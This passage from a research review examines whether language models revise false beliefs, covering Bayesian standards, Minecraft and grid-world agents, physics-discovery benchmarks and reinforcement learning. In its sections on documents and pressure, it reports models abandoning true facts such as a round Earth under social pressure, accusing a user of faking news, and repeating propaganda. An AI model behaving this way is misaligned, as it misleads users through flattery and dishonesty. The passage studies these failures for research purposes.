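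- Beliefs about causes that nobody can change separately. If two variables always change together and no available action affects one without the other, an agent may be unable to tell which is the cause.

- Beliefs that make no difference to any measurement. Lorentz's theory of the aether, in its final form, predicts the same experimental results as Einstein's special relativity, so an agent that believed in an undetectable aether would never make a wrong prediction because of it.

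## Whether models revise a belief when observations contradict it

The fourth premise of Silver's argument is that a model exposed to evidence against a false belief gives up the belief. The simplest test is to leave the model's weights fixed and put the evidence in its context, as a document, a tool's output or a record of its own failed attempts. A changed answer doesn't show that the model reliably corrects false beliefs, because it may also drop a true answer when somebody objects to it.

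### How much an observation should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the standard for rational revision. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to a flat Earth and 0.05 to a round one. It then learns that the hull of a departing ship disappeared before the masts. Suppose an observer would report this with a probability of 0.9 if the Earth is round, and 0.1 if it is flat and haze or waves hid the hull. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

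P(round | ship) / P(flat | ship) = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

After the first sighting, the probability of a round Earth rises to 0.32, so the model should still rate a flat Earth as more likely. A second independent sighting raises the probability to 0.81, and a third to 0.97. A model that initially gave a flat Earth a probability of 0.9999 would need five sightings before it should rate a round Earth as more likely.

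A model can reasonably keep its answer after one contrary observation, but it fails to revise enough if it is still 95 percent sure after three. The opposite failure is to give way to an observation that is about equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, a model might give up a correct answer about the shape of the Earth because a user says "you're wrong", even though that user would object whatever the shape. An objection from someone who usually knows better is evidence, though, and should lower the model's confidence somewhat.

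*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models' probabilities with the ones that Bayes' rule gives, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gives each hypothesis a probability qᵢ and the correct one is pᵢ, this is

D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

If a model's probability for a round Earth should rise from 0.05 to 0.32 after the first sighting, a model that stays at 0.05 and one that jumps to 0.65 both have a divergence of about 0.23. The divergence measures how far a model is from rational revision, but not whether it revised too little or too much. According to the same paper, most systems built to do science rank rival hypotheses by experimental scores or rules of thumb instead of keeping a probability for each. Most other studies measure revision by what a model answers or does next.

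### Wrong recipes in Minecraft

Minecraft is useful for studying persistent errors because players can make most items only from particular other items. An iron nugget, for example, requires an iron ingot, which players get by smelting ore. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an agent called XENON that starts with recipes generated by a language model and corrects them through play. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model whose weights stayed fixed.

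The researchers asked the model for the ingredients of 67 target items and of anything else it mentioned, which brought the total to 75. It listed the right ingredients for 23 percent of the items, and got the quantities right too for only 8 percent. More than half of the recipes included an unnecessary ingredient, and more than half left out an essential one. Twenty-three percent of the items depended on an item that did not exist in the game, so the agent could never have made them by following the recipes.

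Many of these errors were probably guesses, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether rewording the question changed the model's recipes. But the model kept some of its wrong recipes after they had failed. For example, it first proposed getting an iron nugget by mining, and listed iron ore and a crafting table as the requirements. The researchers then showed it the failed attempt, its inventory and the correct recipes for three similar items, and it returned the same recipe. When they asked why the attempt had failed, it answered that it had no iron ore, although the inventory listed two pieces, and it chose mining again. It also had two iron ingots, so crafting the nugget would presumably have worked.

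The model was just as persistent in trying to craft charcoal from eight logs, but this was partly because of faulty feedback. The published prompt for correcting the charcoal plan describes an attempt to mine an iron nugget instead. Even accurate feedback showed only that the attempt had failed. The cause could have been the ingredients, the action, or the separate program that moves the character, so one failure should lower confidence in a recipe only a little, but that doesn't justify repeating exactly the same attempt.

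XENON handles revision with an ordinary algorithm instead of asking the language model. For each item, it counts the successes S and failures F of the three possible actions, which are mining, crafting and smelting. It rules out an action when

F ≥ S + 2.

If the agent has never obtained an item, two failures rule out one action, and six can rule out all three. XENON then deletes the recipe as wrong. It copies the ingredients of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, and raises the quantities each time a revision fails. After several failures, it treats the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the recipes of other items. It also tries again with eight of every resource it has used before, in case the item exists. Once the agent obtains an item, XENON replaces the guessed recipe with what the game actually required.

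After 400 episodes, XENON had the right recipes for about 60 percent of the 67 items in a version of the game with an unreliable controller, and about 90 percent in a version with a better one. An agent that asked the language model to correct itself levelled off at around 40 percent in both versions, as did an agent that could not revise a recipe that kept failing.

Lee and colleagues then moved to a text version of the game, which removed the controller's errors, and changed some of the rules to conflict with what the model had learned. The table shows the share of recipes that were correct at the end under three ways of correcting them, each combined with XENON's method for choosing actions.

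| Recipes corrected by | Normal rules | Changed ingredients | Changed ingredients and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's algorithm | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| The language model | 57% | 30% | 29% |
| Nothing | 53% | 13% | 13% |

The language model did learn something from the feedback, since it got more than twice as many recipes right under the changed rules as an agent with no correction. It did much better in a simple cooking game where each step needed one tool from a short list. Self-correction raised the success rate in that game from 9 to 75 percent, while XENON reached 100 percent. A small model can apparently use feedback when there are few alternatives to try.

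XENON stored the corrected recipes in its records and did not change the language model itself, so the model may still have held the false beliefs. Without those records, it would presumably give the old answer when asked for a recipe.

### Rules that have to pass a test

XENON's method suits recipes, but an agent can also be wrong about how an environment responds to an action. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the language model unchanged and stores what the agent learns as rules outside it. Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent proposes explanations, which it can test by experiment or check against later events.

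A rule can influence the agent's plans only after enough separate episodes, objects and tests have supported it. The surprising observation that suggested the rule is never enough on its own. If the rule later fails, the system narrows it to the cases that still fit, suspends it or retires it. XENON, by contrast, acts on a new guess immediately.

One experiment used a small grid world with a locked door and three keys. The red key matched the door, but only the blue one opened it. After 20 episodes, the working key changed from blue to green without notice. The two main versions of the task had further unexpected rules, such as a box that the agent could lift only with the door shut. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, solved almost none of these episodes when it relied on its own expectations. With EvoBelief, which adds learned rules, it solved 62 percent before the change and 95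 percent after it in one version, and 78 and 82 percent in the other. On new test runs, the model solved 70 percent of episodes with EvoBelief and 1 percent without learned rules.

When Wang and colleagues stopped the agent from running its own experiments, it did no better than the model without learned rules. Ordinary play never produced enough independent support for the important rules. This is some of the clearest evidence for Silver's third premise, that acting gives the model evidence it would otherwise lack, though the result depends partly on how much support EvoBelief requires.

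Two simulated science tasks show that an agent can succeed without learning why, so success is weak evidence that it has corrected a false belief about its environment. In the first, an agent had to work out how a measured property of a crystal determines the right setting for a reactor. EvoBelief, now using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 83 percent of the normal tasks and 58 percent of the harder ones, while three other methods completed none. In the second, an agent had to find which nutrients make a seed grow. On the harder tasks, two of the other methods got the plants to grow 75 percent of the time but scored zero for knowledge of the rule, while EvoBelief completed 83 percent and scored 33 percent for knowledge.

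### Trying again with feedback

In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 20 rounds on each problem, with all earlier attempts kept in the context. In one condition, the models received no feedback. In the others, they saw the results of running their code, a critique written by a language model, or a message saying whether the answer was correct. The table shows the average scores.

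| Feedback | Coding | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 62.5% |
| A model's critique | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| Results of running the code | 75.0% | – |
| Whether the answer was correct | – | 75.1% |

On coding tasks, criticism that contained no outside evidence raised models' scores by seven points, and running the code added only 1.6 more. The models could already find many of these mistakes using what they had learned in training, so much of what looks like learning from consequences may come from thinking about the problem again.

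Correctness messages helped more on the other tasks, but they also make guessing easier. If a question has four possible answers, a model told "incorrect" three times can find the right one by elimination, without identifying what caused its mistakes. Tu and colleagues treat this condition as an upper limit because people rarely have someone at hand who already knows the answer.

Tu and colleagues also gave models false feedback, such as a message after every attempt that the answer was wrong. Scores fell by an average of 7.6 percent on a mathematics competition and 2.6 percent on a set of science questions. They conclude that the models are fairly robust. But these scores come from the best of the 20 rounds, so they would not show a later decline if a model began with the right answer and then abandoned it because of the messages.

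### Laws that differ from the textbook

A model that seems to discover a law of physics in a simulator may be remembering it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by altering the operators or exponents of 12 well-known laws, for instance by making a force depend on the cube of a quantity instead of its square. Each of the 108 resulting laws is presented alone, within a simple system of other equations, and within a complex one, which makes 324 tasks. The model chooses the inputs of an experiment, sees the outputs, and repeats this until it is ready to propose a formula.

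Models that reason at length before answering were much better at finding laws that contradict their textbooks. GPT-5 found a formula of the right form in 72.9 percent of cases, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025 that did not reason at length, averaged 5.3 percent. DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason, averaged 40 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for its V3. When GPT-5 was given a law on its own, it succeeded 92 percent of the time on the easiest laws and 83 percent on the hardest. When the hardest laws were part of a complex system, its success rate was 30 percent.

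The failures are harder to interpret because a model may have kept the familiar law, or it may have rejected it without finding the new one. The harder laws are both less familiar and more complicated, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores don't separate these explanations. Counting how often a model submitted the unaltered textbook law would help.

One result suggests that models stop gathering evidence too soon. A code interpreter improved the scores of weaker models but lowered those of stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the stronger models used the interpreter to fit a formula to the data they already had, and settled for one that fit well enough instead of running more experiments.

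Newer tests use physics that differs more from the known laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for telling the model which variables matter and mostly changing the numbers in a familiar law. Its worlds have unusual kinds of force, which a model investigates by releasing particles and watching where they go. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms in which one law is different, along with a control room where physics is normal. Without the control room, a model that always reports strange physics would look like a good observer.

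*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Models found some laws that fit the data well, but not reliably, and they did not consistently choose the best of the laws they proposed. When they chose a worse law, they had already thought of a better one but could not judge it against the evidence.

A simulator can't show whether a model would give up a false belief about the real world. A model that learns an inverse-cube law of gravity in a game should still believe that real gravity follows an inverse-square law, because the game provides no evidence about real planets.

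### Research agents and contrary results

Research agents face a more realistic version of the problem because they choose their own tests and have to interpret the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, including circuit analysis and the identification of unknown ions. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in the agents' written records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and update.

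In 68 percent of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71 percent it never updated a belief, and in 26 percent it revised one because of a refutation. Some agents may never have got a result that refuted anything, so the last figure doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four.

The averages also include tasks such as setting up a molecular simulation, where an agent mostly has to follow a known procedure and has little to revise. Agents left evidence unused in 82 percent of records for tasks like these and in 60 percent for tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 60 percent figure is more relevant here, and it is still high. But the labels depend on what the agents wrote, so they would miss a revision an agent made without mentioning it. The model that assigned the labels was also one of the models under study.

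Ríos-García and colleagues added steps from earlier successful runs to the agents' context. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, this helped only when the steps covered nearly the whole solution. The software around the model accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. The researchers conclude that better software alone can't fix the problem and that developers need to train models to reason scientifically.

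EvoBelief's results are evidence against the first part of that conclusion, because its software made a large difference to what the same model could do. The two kinds of software that Ríos-García and colleagues compared let a model call tools and read the results, but neither made it keep a list of hypotheses and test them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent with an ordinary planning method went from hypotheses to tests to evidence to new hypotheses without ever stating and updating a belief. When a protocol required this step, the agent went through the whole cycle and linked every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. For the same reason, *EvoSCM* (2026) gives an agent an explicit causal model to revise. Perhaps current models can revise hypotheses fairly well when made to, but seldom do so unprompted.

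### Documents that contradict memory

Evidence that contradicts an assistant's beliefs usually comes from a document that the user pastes in or a search engine finds, since most users never give the assistant an experiment to run. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reviews several studies of such conflicts. In one, Tighidet and colleagues could tell from a model's activations whether it was relying on its training or on the prompt, but models were inconsistent in which one they relied on. In another, Wilie and colleagues tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. Even large models did little better than chance, because they changed some answers too readily and failed to change others.

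In a well-known case from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, told the model that it was 2025. Its training text ended in 2024, and it did not believe him. When he showed it news articles, it accused him of faking them. He then noticed that its search tool was off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date, found that he was right and apologised.

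The model should have thought a later date likely from the start, because people use models long after their training text ends. Its suspicion of the articles was more reasonable, since a user can easily fabricate them. Search results are stronger evidence because the user doesn't control them, so even a lying user is unlikely to produce a whole set of fake ones. The case is only one person's anecdote, but it is a clear example of a model giving up a false belief when it could check for itself. Its checking was closer to reading than to experimenting, because other people had written everything it found.

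Search can also introduce false claims. In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35 percent of their responses, up from 18 percent a year earlier. During that year, chatbots came to rely much more on live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard argues that search exposed them to unreliable sites, including some that propagandists had set up to look like local news.

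Part of the increase came from the models refusing fewer questions. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent. The share of all responses that corrected the false claim also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Some of NewsGuard's questions imitate people trying to produce disinformation, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false answers. Still, a model with search has to judge its sources as well as its own memory, because a model that trusted every document would have believed Karpathy at once but would also believe propagandists.

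### Giving way without evidence

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how the same model can both resist changing its answers and be easily swayed. Experimenters can measure a model's confidence in an answer without leaving it any memory of having given that answer, which is impossible with people. The study used this method to test Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it, and so less likely to change it. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed.

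Bayes' rule gives equal weight to advice that agrees with a model's answer and advice that disagrees with it. Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of one of two answers, and an adviser is right 80 percent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the model should multiply the odds on its answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises its confidence to 90 percent. If the adviser disagrees, it should divide the odds by 4, which lowers its confidence to 37 percent. A model that multiplies the odds by two after agreement and divides them by ten after disagreement gives too little weight to agreement and too much to disagreement. Human raters may encourage this, because they tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

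Sokol and colleagues tested how a model responds when a user disputes a fact without offering relevant evidence. They chose five facts: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. When first given a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat, the model rejected it. The researchers then applied several kinds of pressure in various orders until the model accepted the false statement or said that it could no longer judge.

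The researchers used social pressure on Gemini and a DeepSeek model. They got the models to agree that they and the user were friends, argued that friends trust each other, and led them to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They also used a philosophical argument, challenging Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o for relying on scientific authorities whose claims the models couldn't verify. In some conversations, these models then stated that the Earth is flat.

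That second argument is close to Sutton's complaint about systems that depend on knowledge they can't check. Even if he is right, his complaint gives a model no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one. Being unable to verify either claim might justify lower confidence, but some models asserted the opposite of what they had learned.

The published conversations don't show that these models came to believe in a flat Earth. Under the definition used here, a belief must affect a model's inferences and decisions when nobody is pressing the model to accept it, and the conversations don't test this. The researchers also searched for arguments that worked, and their printed examples don't show how often each argument succeeds. Some models released by February 2026 resisted for longer than those of October 2025 and rejected forms of pressure that had worked before, but the researchers still found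 ways to make models give up or suspend the facts they tested.

Sokol and colleagues point out that people protect their most basic beliefs even when they can't answer an objection. Making a model harder to persuade in this way would be useful if its basic beliefs were true, but it would entrench the error of a model trained by flat-earthers. Developers would have to make models resist pressure that contains no evidence while still responding to observations, and they would need to test both to know whether they had succeeded.

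### How long a correction lasts

A correction that exists only in the context is lost when the context is, so Gemini 3 would have gone back to its outdated belief about the year in a new conversation without search. XENON and EvoBelief avoid this by saving what they learn in an external record. People can inspect such a record and remove mistakes, but it helps only when the system finds and applies the right entry.

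The alternative is to train the correction into the weights. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. An agent attempts a task, and a second language model reviews what happened and writes advice about each step. The advice goes into the agent's prompt and changes the probabilities of its actions. The researchers then train the agent to act more like this when it doesn't have the advice. If π(a | s) is the original probability of action a in situation s, and π′(a | s) is the probability with the advice, the target is

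π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1−α) · π′(a | s)^α,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves. Suppose it has two options and turns left with a probability of 0.8, but with the advice this falls to 0.2. With α = 0.5, training aims for a probability of 0.5.

On four tasks in a simple grid world, the method needed much less experience than standard reinforcement learning to reach about the same final performance. The tasks involved finding objects and opening doors, so the training changed what the agent did in those situations. The researchers did not test whether it also changed what the agent would say about them, or how it would act in a different task that depended on the same facts.

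## Whether reinforcement learning in an environment changes stored beliefs

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it could remove a false belief permanently, unlike a correction in the context. An agent that acts on the belief should fail more often and earn less reward. But an agent can learn which actions earn a reward without learning why, and a reward can't strengthen an action that the agent never tries.

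### From a failed action to a changed belief

Suppose the flat-earthers' model plans voyages in a simulator where the Earth is round. Two distant ports lie on the same latitude, and on the model's flat map the shortest route between them runs due west. On a globe, a route that curves towards the pole is shorter. A ship that sails due west runs out of water and earns a reward of 0, while a ship on the curved route arrives in time and earns 1.

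If the model picks the curved route one time in ten, its average reward is 0.1. With that average subtracted, each plan y for a request x moves the weights in the direction

(R − 0.1) · ∇θ log pθ(y | x).

A plan for the curved route gets a factor of 0.9, and a plan for the westward route gets −0.1. Both kinds of update make the curved route more likely.

The formula contains the probability of a plan, but nothing about the shape of the Earth. To see when the update would reach that belief, let b be how strongly the model's internal state favours a round Earth, and let h be everything else that affects its choice, such as habits it has learned for particular ports. (A real network wouldn't store a belief as a single number.) By the chain rule,

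∇θ log pθ(y | x) = (∂ log pθ / ∂b) · ∇θb + (∂ log pθ / ∂h) · ∇θh.

The first term changes the belief, but it is zero if the model's choice of route doesn't depend on b. The second term changes the habits. For example, the model could earn the full reward by learning to steer north-west whenever a request names these two ports, without changing its belief about the Earth.

Practice on many routes makes the model less likely to learn a separate habit for each one, because a single change to its map would improve its plans for every pair of ports. Even if the map changes, the model's answers about the Earth might not, so researchers have to test the belief outside the task.

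### When a belief prevents its own correction

Now suppose the model is so confident in its flat map that it picks the curved route only once in a million attempts. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

If a model has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the right action, it would need about 690,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. In a choice between two actions, the average update towards the right one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. This is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely but only about a millionth in this case, so the model learns more slowly the more strongly it holds the false belief.

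Group-relative methods such as GRPO, a widely used algorithm, have the model attempt the same problem N times and compare the attempts with one another. The simplest version multiplies the update for attempt i by

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_N)/N.

If every attempt fails, every Aᵢ is zero and the weights don't change. The model could lose ships indefinitely without learning anything from them.

A model can be certain of a proposition and still act against it more often than this. It might sail north to avoid a storm and discover the shorter route by accident. Developers can also give partial credit. If the reward grew with the distance covered, voyages that strayed slightly north would score a little better than the others in the group, so their rewards would no longer all be the same.

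Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs. They trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on written records of nine million puzzle games. In a typical game, the player has to open a chest with one of two tools, say a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never does. In a small share of games, 5 percent for the more reliable rules, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

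P(changed | k failures) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

which is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. If only one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44 percent, so a good player switches after two failures.

In some of the records, the player switched with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives. Models trained on these records did nearly the same, choosing the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10 and 77 percent. The models made better decisions, but their choices no longer matched the probability that the lock had changed. They may still have represented that probability, just as a gambler who always takes the better bet may know the exact odds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured only which tool the models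 favoured, so their results don't show whether the models did.

The researchers then made early switching rare by having most of the recorded games played by a different player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When players switched in 1 of 23 recorded decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The rewards were accurate throughout, but because the key still won most games, they strengthened the habit of trying it, even after two failures, when switching was the better choice.

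Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch:

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N],

where qᵢ is the probability, before reinforcement learning, that an attempt at problem i wins by switching. Half of the runs succeeded when this number was about 35, one in ten when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80. A second success in the same group added little, so runs with groups of 256 did much worse than runs with groups of 4 or 16 that made the same total number of attempts. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before, almost exactly as many as predicted.

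The threshold of 35 is specific to these tiny models and this puzzle, and lower learning rates doubled or tripled it. If it applied to the one-in-a-million route, the model would need about 35 million voyages for an even chance of learning the route.

In the successful runs, the model also generalised widely. In 138 of 210 runs, it learned to switch for none of the nine test rules, in 53 for all nine, and in 19 for some of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one fails. This gives some support to Silver's fourth premise, because a model that learns a general way of responding to failure could correct errors that its training did not directly address. But the model would still start every game by trying the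 key, and would switch only after seeing it fail in that game.

### Agents that learn to succeed

The first experiments with pretrained models used simple text worlds. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called GLAM and applied it to Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million parameters. The model read a description of a room, chose one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "pick up", and earned a reward for reaching its goal. After 250,000 steps, it succeeded in 80 percent of episodes. A network of the same design without pretraining still succeeded in less than 20 percent after 1.5 million steps, so pretraining on text gave the model a very useful starting point, as Patel suggested to Sutton.

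Carta and colleagues also tested the trained model with changed wording. When the objects had invented names, success fell by only 13 percent. When the commands had new names, with "move ahead" in place of "go forward", the trained model succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the untrained one. On a simple navigation task in French, it succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for random moves. Much of what the model learned was therefore too closely tied to particular wordings to count as a belief. The researchers did not ask it questions about its world.

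After 400,000 steps of practice on the navigation task, the model succeeded 82 percent of the time, while a copy trained on the same number of moves by a flawless program reached 73 percent. The flawless program never got lost, so its records presumably contained little about how to recover from a mistake. However, the advantage of practice over imitation was modest, and the imitator's figure has a margin of error of seven points.

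In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, in a kitchen simulator. The model showed something closer to a false belief when it tended to put a tomato and a lettuce on the same cutting board, though a board in this game holds only one item. Their method, TWOSOME, gave the model 0.2 points for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 point for serving the right dish, and deducted 0.1 for serving anything wrong. The model learned the best way to make a tomato salad in 10,000 steps, and a tomato and lettuce salad in 80,000.

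In a simulated house, a language model had to learn that it needed a free hand to turn on the television. Tan and colleagues trained one copy only to heat a pancake in a microwave, then gave it the television task. It succeeded 97 percent of the time, while the untrained model almost never did. The training carried over to a new task, but the model may have learned only how to move objects around that house.

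The researchers also ran four standard language tests before and after training, to check that the model hadn't lost other abilities. None of the tests included a question about cutting boards, and the right answer to one would have been unclear, because a board holds only one item in the game but a real board can hold a tomato and a lettuce. If the model had learned from the game that boards in general hold one item, training would have given it a false belief about kitchens. It should have learned the rule for this game without changing its belief about real boards. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to test it on both.

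By 2026, similar training produced far better agents. Huo, Xing and colleagues (*Learning from Environmental Feedback*, 2026) trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model's success rate rose from 4.1 to 95.3 percent on the household tasks and from 5.2 to 75.9 percent in the shop.

Their method addresses a problem that could itself create false beliefs. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, ordinary training credits every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones. A model that opened an empty drawer on its way to success becomes more likely to open it again, like a sailor who repeats a lucky ritual. Huo and colleagues therefore also score each step by the environment's immediate response. A reply such as "Nothing happens" counts as −1 and a reply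 such as "You open …" as +1, and a run of recent failures brings a further penalty. If C is the combined score for a step, the training multiplies that step's share of the reward by

w = clip(1 + λC, w_min, w_max),

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment and the limits keep it from becoming too large. On the household tasks this gave the small model a slightly higher success rate than the best of the earlier methods, which reached 92.7 percent. These figures measure success within the task. An agent with a few harmless superstitions could score just as well.

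### What trained agents answer outside the task

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) addressed questions that the GLAM and TWOSOME experiments left out. They trained three small models, with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text-based household tasks. The two Flan-T5 models succeeded at most 45 percent of the time before training and more than 90 percent afterwards, when the instructions kept the training format. Rearranging or paraphrasing the same information could lower success by more than 30 percent.

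The researchers then asked a model multiple-choice questions about which object suits a household task. They also had it read a record of what had happened in a place and count the objects there. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training | Choosing an object | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one format | 49.0% | 13.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, four formats | 50.2% | 25.3% |
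| One format, plus a loss that matches formats | 63.2% | 51.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agents about twice as successful but hardly changed which object they chose when questioned. This is the most direct evidence available that an agent can learn to act well in an environment while its answers about that environment barely change.

The last row suggests one reason. The models' internal states for two different situations in the same format were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction). For the same situation in two formats, the similarity was only 0.4 to 0.55. Aissi and colleagues added a loss that pulls together the internal states for the same situation in different formats and pushes apart those for different situations. This gave the model no further facts about the household tasks, but its answers improved considerably. Perhaps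 practice had taught the model things it could use only when the text looked familiar. The extra loss may instead have just improved its reading, which can't be ruled out because the table includes no model trained with the extra loss but without reinforcement learning. The researchers also did not check beforehand which wrong answers were stable false beliefs and which were guesses.

A model can improve much more on such questions by reading records of interaction. *Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) collected experience in the household simulator that Tan and colleagues used. A search program looked for ways to complete chores, and simulated people wandered around moving things at random. The researchers turned the results into written exercises, such as planning a chore, counting the objects on a table, or listing the rooms an apple had passed through.

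After training on these exercises by ordinary prediction, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, improved its accuracy at counting objects from 30 to 67 percent and its score for tracking an object's path from 34 to 99 out of 100. It also improved on types of question it had not been trained on, such as which object is irrelevant to making coffee. It predicted a general sample of text almost as well as before.

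GPT-J read the researchers' written accounts of what happened when other agents acted in the simulator, and never chose an action itself. The experiment is sometimes used to argue for giving language models physical experience, but it supports the case for testimony at least as well. Its exercises also asked for answers directly, unlike the training in the experiment by Aissi and colleagues, where a reward for finishing a chore did not favor any particular answer about it. Both studies mostly tested skills, such as keeping count, rather than propositions that the models had previously believed to be false.

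### Learning from observations as well as rewards

A reward of 0 indicates only that the ship didn't arrive. If the log also records that it ran out of water 300 miles from port, the model could learn something about distances from the failure. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses this kind of information without any reward. One part of the method has the agent reflect on its actions, and the other trains it to predict what each action leads to. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a reproduction of the second part, in which the loss for each step is

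−log pθ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

where hₜ is the situation so far, aₜ is the action, and oₜ₊₁ is the observation that the environment returned. For each task, the researchers ran the base model four times, kept the best attempt and trained the model on three randomly chosen steps from it.

This is the pretraining loss, but the words to predict now come from the environment. Sutton's complaint that a language model predicts what a person would say, and not what will happen, doesn't apply to this kind of training. The model can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails, because a failed voyage still produces observations to predict. It is unclear whether this training changes beliefs outside the task. The same kind of loss implanted beliefs in the experiments with synthetic documents, but those documents discussed each claim in thousands of settings, while a ship's log only records where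 the ship went.

Another approach trains the model to make better use of feedback while it works. In *RLEF* (2024), short for reinforcement learning with execution feedback, the model writes a program for a competition problem, reads the error messages and test results, and tries again. It earns a reward only if its final program passes a separate set of tests. The researchers found that this training taught models to use the feedback over several attempts.

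A model that wrongly believes a library function takes two arguments could learn from this training to fix the call after reading the error message, and still write the same wrong call in the next program. It would have become generally better at revising beliefs within a session, as with the switching rule in the puzzle games, but its stored belief about the function would not have changed. The reward depends on the final program, so the model gains little by getting the call right the first time.

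*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that aims to make a model apply corrections on its first attempt. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong, and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, training reinforces it and teaches the model to act that way without the reflection. Compared with strong reinforcement-learning methods, this raised performance by up to 81 percent in complex environments with many steps and by up to 11 percent on reasoning tasks with tools.

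Reflection can also get around the exploration problem. If a model that reads "sailing due west failed, so try a northern route" takes that route one time in a hundred instead of one in a million, it will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. But this depends on the model thinking of the northern route when it writes the reflection. If it blames the crew for the failure, its reflection will lead it to sail west again with a better crew.

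Developers could also reward the belief itself. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a fault in agents that learn from outcomes alone. Rewarding only outcomes reinforces a correct answer even if the agent guessed it, so the agent's actions may not match the beliefs it states. The researchers train models that take images as input to write down a belief before each action. In one comparison method, another language model checks each stated belief against the latest observation and the true state of the simulator. The researchers' own method rewards a belief for fitting the evidence rather than for being true.

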